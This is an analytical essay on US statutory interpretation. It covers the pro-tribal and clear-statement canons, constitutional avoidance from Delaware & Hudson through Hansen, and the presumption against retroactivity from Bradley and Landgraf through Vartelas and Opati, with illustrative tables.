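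Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, reasoned that a reservation is part of the surrounding state, so Oklahoma could prosecute unless federal law displaced its authority or the prosecution interfered with tribal self-government. He found no relevant ambiguity for the pro-tribal canon to resolve. Gorsuch, in dissent, started from *Worcester v. Georgia*, which held in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. He argued that Oklahoma needed clear permission from Congress and had never obtained it.

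The statute was silent in both cases, so the outcome depended on which side had to point to a clear law. Powell presumed in *Blackfeet* that states cannot tax tribes, so Montana lost because no statute clearly allowed its taxes. Kavanaugh presumed in *Castro-Huerta* that states can prosecute, so Oklahoma did not need a statute authorizing it to do so. The cases are easier to reconcile because the defendant in *Castro-Huerta* was a non-Indian, and punishing a non-Indian interferes less with a tribe than taxing the tribe's income. The Court's membership also mattered, since Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and joined the four *McGirt* dissenters to form the new majority.

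Oklahoma's courts have read *McGirt* narrowly. In *Stroble v. Oklahoma Tax Commission* (2025), the state's supreme court let Oklahoma tax the income of a Creek citizen who lived on the reservation and worked for the tribe, reasoning that the U.S. Supreme Court had not extended *McGirt* beyond criminal law. That is hard to reconcile with *Blackfeet*, under which the state should have had to show that Congress clearly agreed to the tax. Tribes are also suing to stop Oklahoma from requiring their citizens to have state licenses to hunt and fish on reservation land. Law360's *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says* reports that a district judge found their claims plausible enough to proceed.

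### Why tribes get special rules

Federal officials wrote the treaties in English and negotiated through interpreters with people who often could not read them. Courts therefore try to read a treaty as the tribe would have understood it. In 2019, Gorsuch compared this to the ordinary rule that courts read an ambiguous contract against its drafter. The comparison fits treaties well but statutes less well, because tribes do not sign statutes. Collins (2013) credits much of the canon's breadth to Felix Cohen, an Interior Department lawyer whose team generalized the treaty cases into a "cardinal rule" in 1941.

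In *Blackfeet*, Powell instead traced the canons to the "unique trust relationship" between the United States and the Indians. A trustee may have wide powers over someone else's property but must use them for that person's benefit, so a court can reasonably presume that Congress meant to use its power over the tribes for their benefit. In *Lone Wolf*, though, the Court had used the tribes' dependence to justify letting Congress ignore their treaty. A court may also presume an intention Congress did not have. In the 1950s, for example, Congress was trying to end the trust relationship with the Menominee.

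The best argument for requiring a clear statement is probably that tribes governed themselves before the Constitution existed and never agreed to it. O'Connor defended the rule in *Gregory* partly on the ground that states need warning of a federal intrusion so that they can oppose it in Congress. That reason applies more strongly to tribes, which have no seats in either house, than to states, which elect senators. The argument also fits the *Dion* test, because if the aim is to make Congress consider the question, a committee report can show that it did. The argument gives less support to the canon on ambiguous provisions, which applies even when no treaty right or power of self-government is at stake.

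Textualists object to both canons for the reason Stewart gave in *Menominee*. Gluck notes that Kavanaugh has questioned the legitimacy of the pro-tribal canon and would use it only as a tie-breaker. A consistent textualist should also dislike Marshall's reliance in *Dion* on the department's letter and the House report, since Congress enacted neither.

Textualists can accept more of the rule against abrogation than this suggests, because a treaty is law and courts ordinarily presume that a general statute does not implicitly repeal an earlier, more specific law. Montana relied on that presumption against the Blackfeet. It would have helped the Menominee, whose treaty dealt with one reservation while the 1954 act applied state law in general terms. It would protect an old grazing permit or railroad charter in much the same way.

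## Reading statutes to avoid constitutional doubts

The canon of constitutional avoidance applies when Congress's power is in question. If one reading of a statute might violate the Constitution and another would not, a court adopts the reading that would not. Treaty rights cases are different because Congress's power to end a treaty right is undisputed, and courts ask only whether Congress has used it.

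The canon has two versions, which Adrian Vermeule called classical and modern avoidance in his 1997 article *Saving Constructions*. Both require a statute with at least two plausible readings. Under classical avoidance, the court decides whether one reading would be unconstitutional. If so, it adopts the other. If not, the canon has no effect and the court chooses the reading it thinks best. Under modern avoidance, the court rejects a reading that raises serious constitutional doubt, without deciding whether the Constitution forbids it.

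The Supreme Court's 2012 decision on health insurance used classical avoidance. The Affordable Care Act provided that most people "shall" have insurance and charged them a payment if they did not. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the law read most naturally as a command to buy insurance. He concluded that Congress had no power to issue that command, and then upheld the law by reading it as a tax on going without insurance. Under modern avoidance, he could have adopted the tax reading as soon as he saw that the command raised a serious constitutional question.

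According to Slocum (2019), the Court usually says avoidance has a modest effect because the reading that avoids the constitutional doubt must be "fairly possible" or "plausible", while critics, including dissenting justices, complain that it lets courts "rewrite laws". The canon's effect depends on which readings judges will accept as plausible.

### From coal trains to Brandeis

The Court explained the modern version in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909). A 1906 law barred railroads from carrying across state lines goods in which they had an interest, "direct or indirect". Several railroads owned shares in coal companies and argued that the law was unconstitutional. Justice Edward White read "interest" to mean a legal interest in the coal itself, so a railroad could still carry coal for a company in which it merely held shares.

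White also argued that courts should not wait for proof that a reading is unconstitutional. If a court first held one reading unconstitutional and then adopted another, its constitutional ruling would have been unnecessary. He concluded that the canon must also cover readings that raise "grave and doubtful constitutional questions".

This argument works when the court would have accepted the safer reading anyway, but not when that reading is the worse one, because then the constitutional ruling is the court's only reason for adopting it. Chief Justice Roberts gave essentially this answer in 2012, when other justices objected that he did not need to discuss whether Congress could command people to buy insurance.

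In *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), the Court considered a law that gave an official "full power and authority" to decide all questions about injured dockworkers' claims. The Court read the law to let judges review whether the claimant was an employee, and it described the test as whether a reading that avoids the constitutional question is "fairly possible".

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in *Crowell*, but he made its test famous four years later in his concurrence in *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority*. Shareholders of a power company had challenged its contract with the Authority, a federal agency that sold electricity, and the majority held that the contract was constitutional. Brandeis agreed with the result but thought the Court should not have decided the constitutional question, because the shareholders had no right to sue. He listed seven rules for avoiding constitutional decisions.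 One affects which question a court answers, by telling it to decide a case on nonconstitutional grounds if it can. Another repeats the "fairly possible" test from *Crowell*, which affects what a statute means for everyone.

### Unions in Catholic schools

The National Labor Relations Act protects workers who want to form a union. In the 1970s, the board that enforces it held union elections among lay teachers at two groups of Catholic high schools in Illinois and Indiana. The teachers chose unions, but the schools refused to bargain, and the board ordered them to do so. The schools argued that the board's supervision would violate the First Amendment's protection of religion.

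In *NLRB v. Catholic Bishop of Chicago* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled for the schools by five votes to four without deciding their First Amendment claim. Chief Justice Warren Burger found only that the board's involvement created "a significant risk" of violating the amendment. A school accused of treating a teacher unfairly might answer that its faith required the decision, and the board would then have to judge whether the clergy were sincere. Because of that risk, Burger would not read the Act to cover the teachers without "the affirmative intention of the Congress clearly expressed".

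This requirement turned avoidance into a clear-statement rule. Under the *Crowell* test, the schools would have needed only a plausible reading of the Act that excluded them, but Burger required evidence that Congress had meant to include them. The change mattered greatly because the Act covered every employer outside eight listed exceptions, none of which mentioned schools. Burger conceded that Congress had used "very broad terms".

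Justice William Brennan, in dissent, accused the majority of inventing its canon to decide this case. The phrase about affirmative intention came from earlier decisions on foreign seamen, where the concern was relations with other countries. Brennan also had strong evidence of what Congress wanted. In 1947, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted religious and educational organizations, but Congress enacted an exemption only for nonprofit hospitals. It repealed that exemption in 1974, when the Senate also rejected one for hospitals run by religious groups. Burger's best evidence was a 1935 Senate report that gave a professor's dispute with a college as an example of what the Act did not cover.

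Brennan clearly had the better reading of the statute. But Burger's rule was milder than the one the Court adopted for state immunity six years later, because he looked for Congress's intention in the legislative history. A committee report that discussed parochial schools might have satisfied him, much as a committee report helped end the right to hunt eagles in *Dion*.

### How long the government may detain someone

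After a final order of removal, the government has 90 days to remove a noncitizen from the country. Under a federal statute, it "may" detain some people longer. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the government wanted to keep holding men whom no country would accept. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five justices, thought that detaining lawfully admitted people indefinitely would raise a serious constitutional problem. He found "may" ambiguous because it suggests discretion but not necessarily unlimited discretion. He therefore read into the statute a limit that its text does not mention, allowing detention only for as long as removal reasonably required, which he presumed to be six months.

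Four years later, in *Clark v. Martinez* (2005), the Supreme Court considered whether the limit also protected people whom the United States had never formally admitted. Sergio Martinez and Daniel Benitez had come from Cuba in the 1980 Mariel boatlift, and officials had let them stay temporarily. Both later committed serious crimes, and the government had no prospect of returning them to Cuba. The government argued that the constitutional concern in *Zadvydas* did not extend to people in their position.

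Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in *Zadvydas*, but in *Clark* he wrote for seven justices that the *Zadvydas* limit protected the two Cubans. The same sentence in the statute covered both groups, so it could not permit unlimited detention of one and limited detention of the other. Scalia reasoned that if an ambiguous statute needs a narrow reading in any of its applications, "the lowest common denominator, as it were, must govern".

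Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that people ordinarily cannot attack a law because it would be unconstitutional as applied to someone else. The traditional canon, he wrote, had required judges to find a reading unconstitutional as applied to the person in court before rejecting it. Congress had also directed that if some applications of the statute were invalid, the others should survive. Scalia answered that Martinez and Benitez were asserting their own rights under the statute, and that Thomas's approach would make every statute "a chameleon" whose meaning changed from case to case.

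Thomas had a good counterexample in the immunity cases. A federal law pauses filing deadlines for "any claim" of a certain kind, and the Court had held that this includes claims against counties but not claims against states. Scalia maintained that the law still had a single meaning and did not apply to states. That distinction is weak, but his approach lets people know what a statute means without first asking whose rights are at stake. The drawback is that a constitutional doubt about applying a law to one group can narrow it for everyone else.

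The Supreme Court majority in *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018) was much less willing to find an implied time limit. Alejandro Rodriguez had lived in the United States as a lawful permanent resident since 1987. In 2004, after he was convicted of a drug offense and vehicle theft, the government detained him and tried to deport him. Three years later, still fighting deportation, he asked for a hearing on whether he could be released on bond. An appeals court used avoidance to require such hearings every six months.

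Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, reversed. He quoted *Clark*'s statement that the canon chooses between "competing plausible interpretations", so the test is the same in both decisions. But he found the appeals court's interpretation implausible. Two of the detention provisions stated that people "shall be detained" for their asylum or removal proceedings. Another allowed release "only if" it was necessary to protect a witness and the person was neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Alito wrote that a court using the canon "must interpret the statute, not rewrite it", and he called *Zadvydas* "notably generous".

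Breyer dissented with Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor. According to publicdefenders.us, he invoked the practice of reading a statute to avoid both unconstitutionality and "grave doubts upon that score". He argued that a person on bail with a curfew is still "detained" because the law restricts their freedom. Alito found this contrary to ordinary English. The dictionary they both used defines "detain" partly as keeping someone "under restraint", so Breyer's reading of that word was not absurd, but he had no comparable answer to "only if".

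The different results are defensible, since "may" leaves more room for an implied limit than "shall" does. But the ordinary meaning of "may" does not include a six-month limit. *Clark* shows how far the Court will follow a strained reading it has already adopted, though in *Jennings* it was reluctant to create another.

Refusing to use avoidance leaves the constitutional question open. In *Jennings*, eight justices sent the question of whether long detention without a hearing is constitutional back to the appeals court without deciding it. UC Davis School of Law's *Court Tees up Issue of the Constitutionality of Indefinite Immigration Detention* notes that Justice Elena Kagan took no part, probably because she had worked on the case as solicitor general. Breyer thought the majority's reading would probably make the statute unconstitutional, according to SCOTUSblog.

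### A utility district and the Voting Rights Act

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and localities, mostly in the South, to get federal permission, known as preclearance, before changing their election rules. A "political subdivision" could ask a court to release it from this requirement if it had kept a clean record for ten years. A small utility district in Austin, Texas, with an elected board wanted to be released. Nobody had ever found racial discrimination in its elections. The district also argued that if the Act did not let it apply for release, preclearance was unconstitutional.

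In *Northwest Austin Municipal Utility District Number One v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a utility district could apply for release from the Voting Rights Act's preclearance requirement, even though it did not meet the Act's definition of a political subdivision. The Act defined the term as a county or parish, or in some places another body that registered voters, and the district registered none. Writing for eight justices, Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on earlier decisions that had confined this definition to another part of the Act, and partly on doubts about whether the preclearance requirement was constitutional. Only 17 of more than 12,000 covered subdivisions had won release since 1982, and he thought it unlikely that Congress had wanted so few.

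Roberts also wrote several pages about the question he declined to decide. He wrote that the Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs", but its formula for choosing which places to cover used data more than 35 years old. The Act also treated some states differently from others, contrary to a principle he called "equal sovereignty".

Letting the district apply for release solved neither problem, because the old formula still governed everyone else. In avoidance cases, the safer reading usually removes the constitutional doubt, but here it mainly gave the Court another ground for deciding the dispute, as Brandeis had recommended in *Ashwander*.

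Four years later, an Alabama county raised the constitutional question again. In *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), Roberts wrote for five justices that the coverage formula was unconstitutional, which left almost no jurisdictions subject to preclearance. He quoted his earlier statements about current needs and equal sovereignty as the deciding principles, and noted that Congress could have updated the formula after the 2009 decision but had not. Ginsburg and Breyer, who had joined the 2009 opinion, were among the four dissenters.

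The principle of equal sovereignty shows how constitutional avoidance can go wrong. When the Court upheld the Voting Rights Act in 1966, it wrote that the principle concerned only the terms on which states join the Union. Chief Justice Roberts quoted that passage in 2009 but replaced the limiting words with an ellipsis. The omission mattered less then, because the Court did not decide the constitutional question. But in 2013, he could cite the principle as one that eight justices had already endorsed.

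In the Court's defense, it gave Congress four years' warning before striking down the formula, and it would have given none if it had decided the question in 2009. But a warning is useful only if its reasoning is sound, and a court has less cause to examine its reasoning carefully when it declines to decide the question.

### A hundred doubtful statutes

Suppose courts interpret 100 ambiguous statutes. For each statute, the better reading is broad but constitutionally doubtful, and a narrower reading is plausible and clearly constitutional. Assume that half the broad readings are constitutional.

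A court using classical avoidance decides all 100 constitutional questions. If it makes no mistakes, it narrows the 50 statutes whose broad readings are invalid and leaves the other 50 alone. A court using modern avoidance decides none of the questions and narrows all 100 statutes. The table also includes a classical court that gets one question in ten wrong.

| Version | Constitutional questions decided | Valid laws narrowed | Invalid readings left in force |
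|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical, no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Classical, 10% mistakes | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Modern | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The modern court narrows 45 more valid laws than the fallible classical court and stops five more unconstitutional readings, a ratio of nine to one. That ratio depends on how serious a doubt must be before courts use the canon. If they used it only where 90% of the broad readings were unconstitutional, the modern court would narrow nine more valid laws and stop nine more unconstitutional readings, a much better ratio.

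The rule in *Catholic Bishop* also applies to unambiguous statutes, which classical and modern avoidance do not cover. Suppose there are 20 more statutes whose text clearly supports the doubtful reading without mentioning the sensitive case, and that half of those readings are again valid. A court requiring a clear statement would narrow all 20, bringing the number of valid laws narrowed to 60.

Nobody knows how often the broader reading of a law narrowed under the canon would have been constitutional. In *Clark*, Scalia's opinion for the Court cited examples, collected by Vermeule, of laws the Court had narrowed because of a constitutional question that it later resolved in favor of the broader reading. Scalia used them as evidence that applying the canon is different from making a constitutional ruling. Vermeule's article compared avoidance with severability, where a court strikes down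 only the invalid part of a law and keeps the rest. Both can save a statute, but under modern avoidance the court doesn't decide whether the broader reading would have been invalid.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had made the broader criticism in 1983, arguing that avoidance surrounds the Constitution with a judge-made "penumbra", a zone in which laws are valid but courts still refuse to give them full effect. The 50 valid laws in the example lie in that zone. In *Law as Equilibrium* (1994), Eskridge and Frickey wrote that most of the Court's constitutional activism on national policies had moved into the quasi-constitutional rules they had described two years earlier.

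Legal philosopher Frederick Schauer disputed the usual claim that avoidance is a form of judicial restraint. He argued that a court that gives a statute a meaning it would otherwise have rejected still overrides Congress's choice, and does so without explaining why the Constitution requires that result. His argument is strongest when the reading that avoids constitutional doubt is a much worse interpretation of the statute than the one that raises it. If the two readings are nearly equal, the court takes little from Congress by choosing either.

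Fish goes further in *Constitutional Avoidance as Interpretation and as Remedy*, arguing that the Court has used the canon to adopt readings that were not plausible at all. His examples include the decisions on health insurance, voting rights and chemical weapons. He treats avoidance as a possible remedy as well as a method of interpretation. That would make a strained reading easier to defend after a court has found a constitutional violation, as Roberts did in the health insurance case. It would not help defend the reading in *Catholic Bishop*, where the Court found only a risk of a violation.

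### Rights that courts underenforce

Defenders of modern avoidance can answer that courts should narrow some of the 50 valid laws because they affect rights that courts do not fully enforce directly. In immigration law, for example, courts have long given Congress unusual freedom. A detainee who would lose a constitutional case might still benefit from a narrow reading, and Congress could still write a clearer law. The law professor Ernest Young calls such protections resistance norms because they make a government action harder without forbidding it.

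Protecting an underenforced right is a better justification than the one Scalia gave in *Clark*, where he presumed that Congress does not intend readings that raise serious constitutional doubts. Thomas presumed the opposite, that Congress wants its laws to go as far as the Constitution permits. Neither offered much evidence about Congress. The underenforcement justification does not depend on either presumption, but those who rely on it must admit that judges are favoring one side.

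It also requires that Congress be able to respond. Thomas argued that Congress could not really overrule *Zadvydas*, because Breyer's opinion had made clear that a more explicit law would be unconstitutional too. Soon after the decision, Congress authorized longer detention of certain dangerous noncitizens, in renewable six-month periods. Scalia cited this law as proof that Congress could act, while Thomas thought Congress had carefully stayed within the limits the Court had set. The law fits Thomas's account at least as well as Scalia's.

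*Catholic Bishop* is easier to defend on this ground because Burger did not say that a law covering the teachers would be unconstitutional, and Congress could have covered them with a few words. The courts would then have had to decide the First Amendment question, but they would have been certain that Congress wanted it decided.

### The justices in 2025 and 2026

The Roberts Court became known early on for using avoidance boldly in prominent cases. But in *Passive Avoidance*, Krishnakumar (2019) counted only one majority opinion since 2012 in which the canon had played a significant role. She found that the justices had instead begun to read exceptions or conditions into statutes without mentioning the constitutional problem they were avoiding. If she is right, counting references to the canon understates its influence, and decisions that use the canon without naming it are harder to criticize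 for doing so.

The Court still invoked the canon in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for seven justices that a law against encouraging illegal immigration covered only intentionally soliciting or facilitating certain unlawful acts. She thought this was the best reading, but added that the Court would adopt it to avoid a free-speech problem even if it were only a possible reading.

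In 2025, The New Republic's *The Obscure Legal Doctrine Guiding the Supreme Court Into Oblivion* blamed avoidance for the Court's hesitancy to restrain the Trump administration. This applies the canon far too broadly. The Court's habit of postponing constitutional rulings may explain some of its caution, but that habit is different from choosing a reading of a statute that avoids constitutional doubts.

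The justices disagreed more openly about canons in February 2026, when the Court held 6–3 that an emergency-powers law did not authorize the president to impose tariffs, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *The Supreme Court in Review*. The canon at issue was the major questions doctrine, but the arguments also bear on avoidance. Gluck reports that Barrett objected to canons that make a judge adopt an "inferior-but-tenable reading", which is hard to square with her fallback argument in *Hansen*. Justice Neil Gorsuch was willing to apply a canon to an unambiguous statute to protect the constitutional separation of powers, a position close to the defense of avoidance as a way to protect underenforced rights. Gluck also notes that Justice Brett Kavanaugh objects to ambiguity tests and extends that objection to avoidance.

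## Laws that reach back in time

Congress usually specifies when a statute takes effect, but it often leaves open whether the statute covers events that have already happened. The Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal punishment but allows most retroactive civil laws, so the judge in a civil case usually has to work out whether Congress meant the statute to apply retroactively. By 1990, the Supreme Court had given lower courts two contradictory instructions about what to assume when a statute did not address retroactivity.

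### Two instructions that conflicted

*Bradley v. Richmond School Board* (1974) arose from a lawsuit over segregated schools in Richmond, Virginia. In 1971, a judge ordered the school board to pay $43,355 toward the legal fees of the Black families who had sued, although no statute provided for such an award. Congress enacted one in 1972, while the board's appeal was pending. The Supreme Court applied the new statute to work the lawyers had done before it was enacted. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a court should apply the law in force when it decides a case, unless doing so would cause "manifest injustice" or Congress had indicated otherwise.

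The Court gave the opposite instruction in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), a dispute about Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. In 1981, the government changed how it calculated limits on payments to hospitals. A judge struck down the change because officials had not invited public comment. The government reissued the rule in 1984, backdated it to July 1981, and made seven hospitals return more than $2 million. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a unanimous Court, ruled for the hospitals. "Retroactivity is not favored in the law," he wrote, and courts should not read a statute or regulation as retroactive unless its language requires it. He added that an agency may not issue retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

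The Court had already limited *Bradley* in one area. In *Bennett v. New Jersey* (1985), it refused to use new standards to decide whether a state had misused earlier education grants, because a state's obligations generally depend on the law in force when it received the money. After *Bowen*, the appeals courts disagreed about which presumption to apply to other laws. In a brief in *Bailes v. United States*, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund asked the justices to settle the matter and complained that government lawyers were arguing for both presumptions in different cases.

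### Barbara Landgraf's appeal

Barbara Landgraf worked the night shift at a plastic bag factory in Tyler, Texas, from 1984 to 1986. A coworker, John Williams, repeatedly harassed her. Her supervisor did nothing, but the personnel manager reprimanded Williams and transferred him. Landgraf quit four days later. In July 1989, she sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination. The trial judge found that Williams had sexually harassed her, but not so severely that she had to resign. Title VII did not then allow damages for harassment that had not cost the victim her job or pay, so she got nothing.

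On November 21, 1991, while Barbara Landgraf's appeal was pending, the president signed the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act let victims of intentional discrimination recover compensatory and punitive damages, and it let either side demand a jury when the plaintiff sought those damages. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court considered whether she could have a new trial under the Act.

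Congress had passed a similar bill in 1990 that expressly applied to pending cases. The president vetoed it, partly because of its "unfair retroactivity rules", and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The 1991 Act provided only that it "shall take effect upon enactment", except where it specified otherwise. Two sections excluded earlier conduct, one protecting a single company in an existing lawsuit and the other concerning American employers abroad. Landgraf argued that these exceptions would be pointless unless the rest of the Act applied to earlier conduct.

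Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, thought two minor sections could not support such an important conclusion. Congress had written an explicit command the year before, so it knew how to do so. He concluded that members had "agreed to disagree" and left the question to the courts.

Stevens then gave courts a two-step test. A judge first asks whether Congress expressly prescribed the statute's reach in time. If so, the judge follows that instruction. If not, the judge asks whether applying the statute would impair rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. A statute that would do any of these things does not cover earlier events unless Congress clearly intended it to.

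Punitive damages plainly failed the second step, since they punish a defendant much as a criminal sentence does. Compensatory damages were a harder question because harassment had already been illegal, but Stevens held that they would still add a new burden to completed conduct. Businesses plan around what a violation may cost them, and under the old law this employer owed nothing if it corrected the problem before conditions forced Landgraf out.

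Many other changes can apply to old events without a clear statement. A new rule about jurisdiction usually affects which court hears a claim rather than what the defendant owes. Procedural rules govern how people conduct a lawsuit, so the right to a jury would have applied at later trials if Congress had not tied it to damages. An injunction controls future conduct, so a judge uses current law to decide whether to issue one. Stevens also put attorney's fees in this group because they are separate from the main dispute. That let him keep the result in *Bradley* while denying that it created a general presumption in favor of new law.

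His main reason for the presumption was fairness. People should be able to find out what the law is before they act, and the government should not lightly upset arrangements they made in reliance on it. He also worried that legislators might use retroactive laws against unpopular groups. But such laws can have good purposes, such as correcting a mistake, so he required only that Congress itself decide that the benefits outweigh the unfairness.

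Blackmun, who had written *Bradley*, dissented alone. He argued that nobody has a "vested right to do wrong" and that employers had known for almost thirty years that discrimination was illegal. This responds well to the concern about notice but less well to the concern about expectations. A driver who knows that speeding is illegal could still fairly object if the legislature raised the fine for last year's offense from $100 to $10,000.

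The presumption also settled a question that the political bargain behind the 1991 Act had left open. Supporters of retroactivity had failed to get it into the Act, and opponents had failed to get an explicit ban. By treating the Act's silence as a refusal, the Court gave the opponents what they wanted. The reverse presumption would have favored the supporters in the same way. Congress could have avoided either result by stating whether the Act applied to pending cases.

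### Two tests and one timeline

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Kennedy and Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that Landgraf should lose but rejected much of Stevens's reasoning. Stevens had examined the legislative history for evidence of Congress's intent. Scalia complained that this turned a clear-statement rule into a "discernible legislative intent" rule, which is weaker and closer to a rebuttable presumption.

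He also proposed a different test for retroactivity. A judge should identify the activity a provision regulates and apply the provision only if that activity occurs after the provision takes effect. Most statutes regulate what people do outside court, so they do not cover earlier conduct. A rule about expert testimony regulates trials, so it applies if the expert testifies after the rule takes effect.

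Suppose a company illegally fires a worker on March 1, 2021. A new employment law takes effect on January 1, 2022, with no provision on whether it applies to earlier events. The worker sues on June 1, 2022, an expert testifies in February 2023, and the court gives judgment on March 1, 2023. In April, the company bids for a public contract.

| New provision | Stevens's test | Regulated activity under Scalia's test | Result under Scalia's test |
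|---|---|---|---|
| Double damages for illegal firing | Does not apply, because it increases liability for a past act | The firing, March 2021 | Does not apply |
| Limits on expert testimony | Applies as a procedural rule | The testimony, February 2023 | Applies |
| Attorney's fees for workers who win | Applies, as in *Bradley* | Filing the suit, June 2022 | Applies |
| Injunctions against further illegal firings | Applies, because it concerns future conduct | The court's order, March 2023 | Applies |
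| No public contracts for companies that have illegally fired anyone | Doubtful, because it adds a burden to a past act | The bid, April 2023 | Applies |

If the law had instead taken effect on January 1, 2023, after the worker sued but before judgment, the two tests might also give different results on fees. Stevens would still allow them. Scalia might not, because if Congress offers fees to encourage people to sue, the relevant event is the filing, which happened before the law took effect. But he conceded that Congress might offer fees to help people carry on a lawsuit, in which case the relevant event would be the end of the case. The result under his test therefore depends on how the judge understands the provision's purpose.

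### How much reliance matters

The public contract rule in the table resembles several immigration laws that attach new consequences to old convictions. Enrico St. Cyr pleaded guilty to a drug offense in March 1996. His conviction made him deportable, but he could ask the attorney general for a waiver. Congress abolished the waiver in a law that took effect in April 1997, and the government then tried to deport him without considering one.

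In *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), Stevens first held that courts could hear the case, partly to avoid a constitutional question. Four dissenters, including O'Connor, thought Congress had taken that power away. Stevens then applied the first step of *Landgraf* strictly, requiring language "so clear that it could sustain only one interpretation". Neither an effective date nor Congress's overhaul of immigration law as a whole was enough. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress had been clear enough when it applied a new definition to convictions entered "before, on, or after" its enactment. *St. Cyr* brought the presumption against retroactivity closer to the rule Scalia had wanted in *Landgraf*, although Stevens still mentioned legislative history.

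At the second step, Stevens emphasized that defendants who plead guilty give up a trial in exchange for some benefit. Charles Jideonwo, who had a similar case in another court, had bargained for a sentence of less than five years so that he could still seek a waiver. Stevens thought it unfair for the government to take away what defendants expected from such bargains after prosecutors had received their side.

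This reasoning suggested that people might have to show they had relied on the old law. In *Ponnapula v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said such a requirement would create "a strange 'presumption'" that arose only after someone proved actual reliance.

The Supreme Court quoted that remark with approval in *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012). Panagis Vartelas, a lawful permanent resident from Greece, had helped a business partner make counterfeit travelers' checks and pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 1994. Until the 1996 immigration law, residents with such a conviction could make short trips abroad without risking their status. When Vartelas returned from a week in Greece in 2003, an officer treated him as a newcomer seeking admission, and the government moved to deport him.

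An appeals court ruled against Vartelas because it would "border on the absurd" to think he had consulted immigration law before committing his crime. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six justices, answered that a person need not prove reliance, though likely reliance strengthens the case. Vartelas had probably relied on the old law when he decided to plead guilty. The National Immigrant Justice Center's *Vartelas v. Holder* adds an argument from the group's own brief, that requiring individual proof would give one statute different meanings for different people. Scalia had made a similar argument about detention in *Clark*.

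Scalia dissented in *Vartelas*. He thought the case was easy because the law regulated reentry, and Vartelas had reentered seven years after Congress passed it. He also pointed to laws that keep people with old convictions from working with children or getting student loans. Those laws add a "new disability" to past events, he said, but nobody regards them as retroactive. Ginsburg replied that the laws about working with children address a present danger and that the loan law has "a prospective thrust". Scalia said he could not imagine what that phrase meant, and asked why Congress might not also consider it dangerous to readmit people with criminal records.

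Ginsburg's distinctions are weak, and Scalia's test gives a clearer answer, but his test would also let Congress penalize past conduct by attaching the penalty to an ordinary later act. A law that fined former smokers for entering restaurants would be prospective under his reasoning because they could avoid the fine by eating at home, just as he thought Vartelas could have avoided the penalty by staying in the United States. A clear-statement rule is especially useful against such laws because legislators can easily miss a burden on past conduct when the text appears to regulate only the future.

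Reliance mattered in a different way in *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004). Maria Altmann, who had fled Austria after Nazi Germany annexed it, sued to recover six Gustav Klimt paintings that had belonged to her uncle. She alleged that the Austrian Gallery had obtained them wrongfully during and after the war. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 allows some suits over property taken in violation of international law. Austria argued that American courts would have treated it as completely immune in 1948, when much of the alleged wrongdoing took place, and that the Act did not remove this immunity retroactively.

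Stevens, writing for six justices, ruled for Altmann. In the Act's preamble, Congress had told courts to decide immunity claims "henceforth" by the Act's principles. Stevens thought this might not be explicit enough for *Landgraf*, but held that *Landgraf* did not control the case. The *Landgraf* presumption protects private parties who planned their conduct around the law, while foreign immunity mainly spares governments the present inconvenience of a lawsuit. Congress and the president can grant or withdraw this immunity, so Stevens followed their most recent decision, the Act.

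Together, *Altmann* and *Vartelas* suggest that courts consider whether people generally rely on a certain kind of rule, not whether a particular person did. Judges therefore do not have to determine what a counterfeiter like Vartelas was thinking. But a government deciding whether to keep looted paintings might also consider where the owners could sue, so Austria's claim of reliance was not obviously weaker than Vartelas's.

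### Wording that was clear enough

In 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Victims and their relatives sued Sudan, accusing it of helping the bombers. Foreign states were then generally immune from punitive damages. In 2008, Congress created a new federal claim for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, expressly allowed punitive damages, and let some existing plaintiffs use it. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, the trial court awarded $4.3 billion in punitive damages, but an appeals court held that Congress had not clearly authorized them for attacks before the 2008 law.

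The Supreme Court disagreed in *Opati v. Republic of Sudan*, decided without dissent in May 2020, as SCOTUSblog records. Justice Neil Gorsuch read the 2008 provision that authorized punitive damages for the new claim together with those that opened the claim to victims of past attacks. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* notes that he rejected Sudan's argument that Congress had to repeat the words "punitive damages" in the provisions about earlier cases. Four years later, in *Kirtz*, he combined separate provisions in the same way to find a waiver of immunity.

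Sudan also wanted an especially strict clear-statement rule for retroactive punitive damages because they raise constitutional concerns. Gorsuch declined to create one and suggested that a party with a constitutional objection should challenge the statute directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Permits Retroactive Punitive Damages Against Sudan in Terrorism Cases* explains that the victims had hoped to extend *Altmann* to their claims, but that the Court did not need to decide whether the usual presumption against retroactivity protects foreign governments, because the text was clear enough to overcome it.

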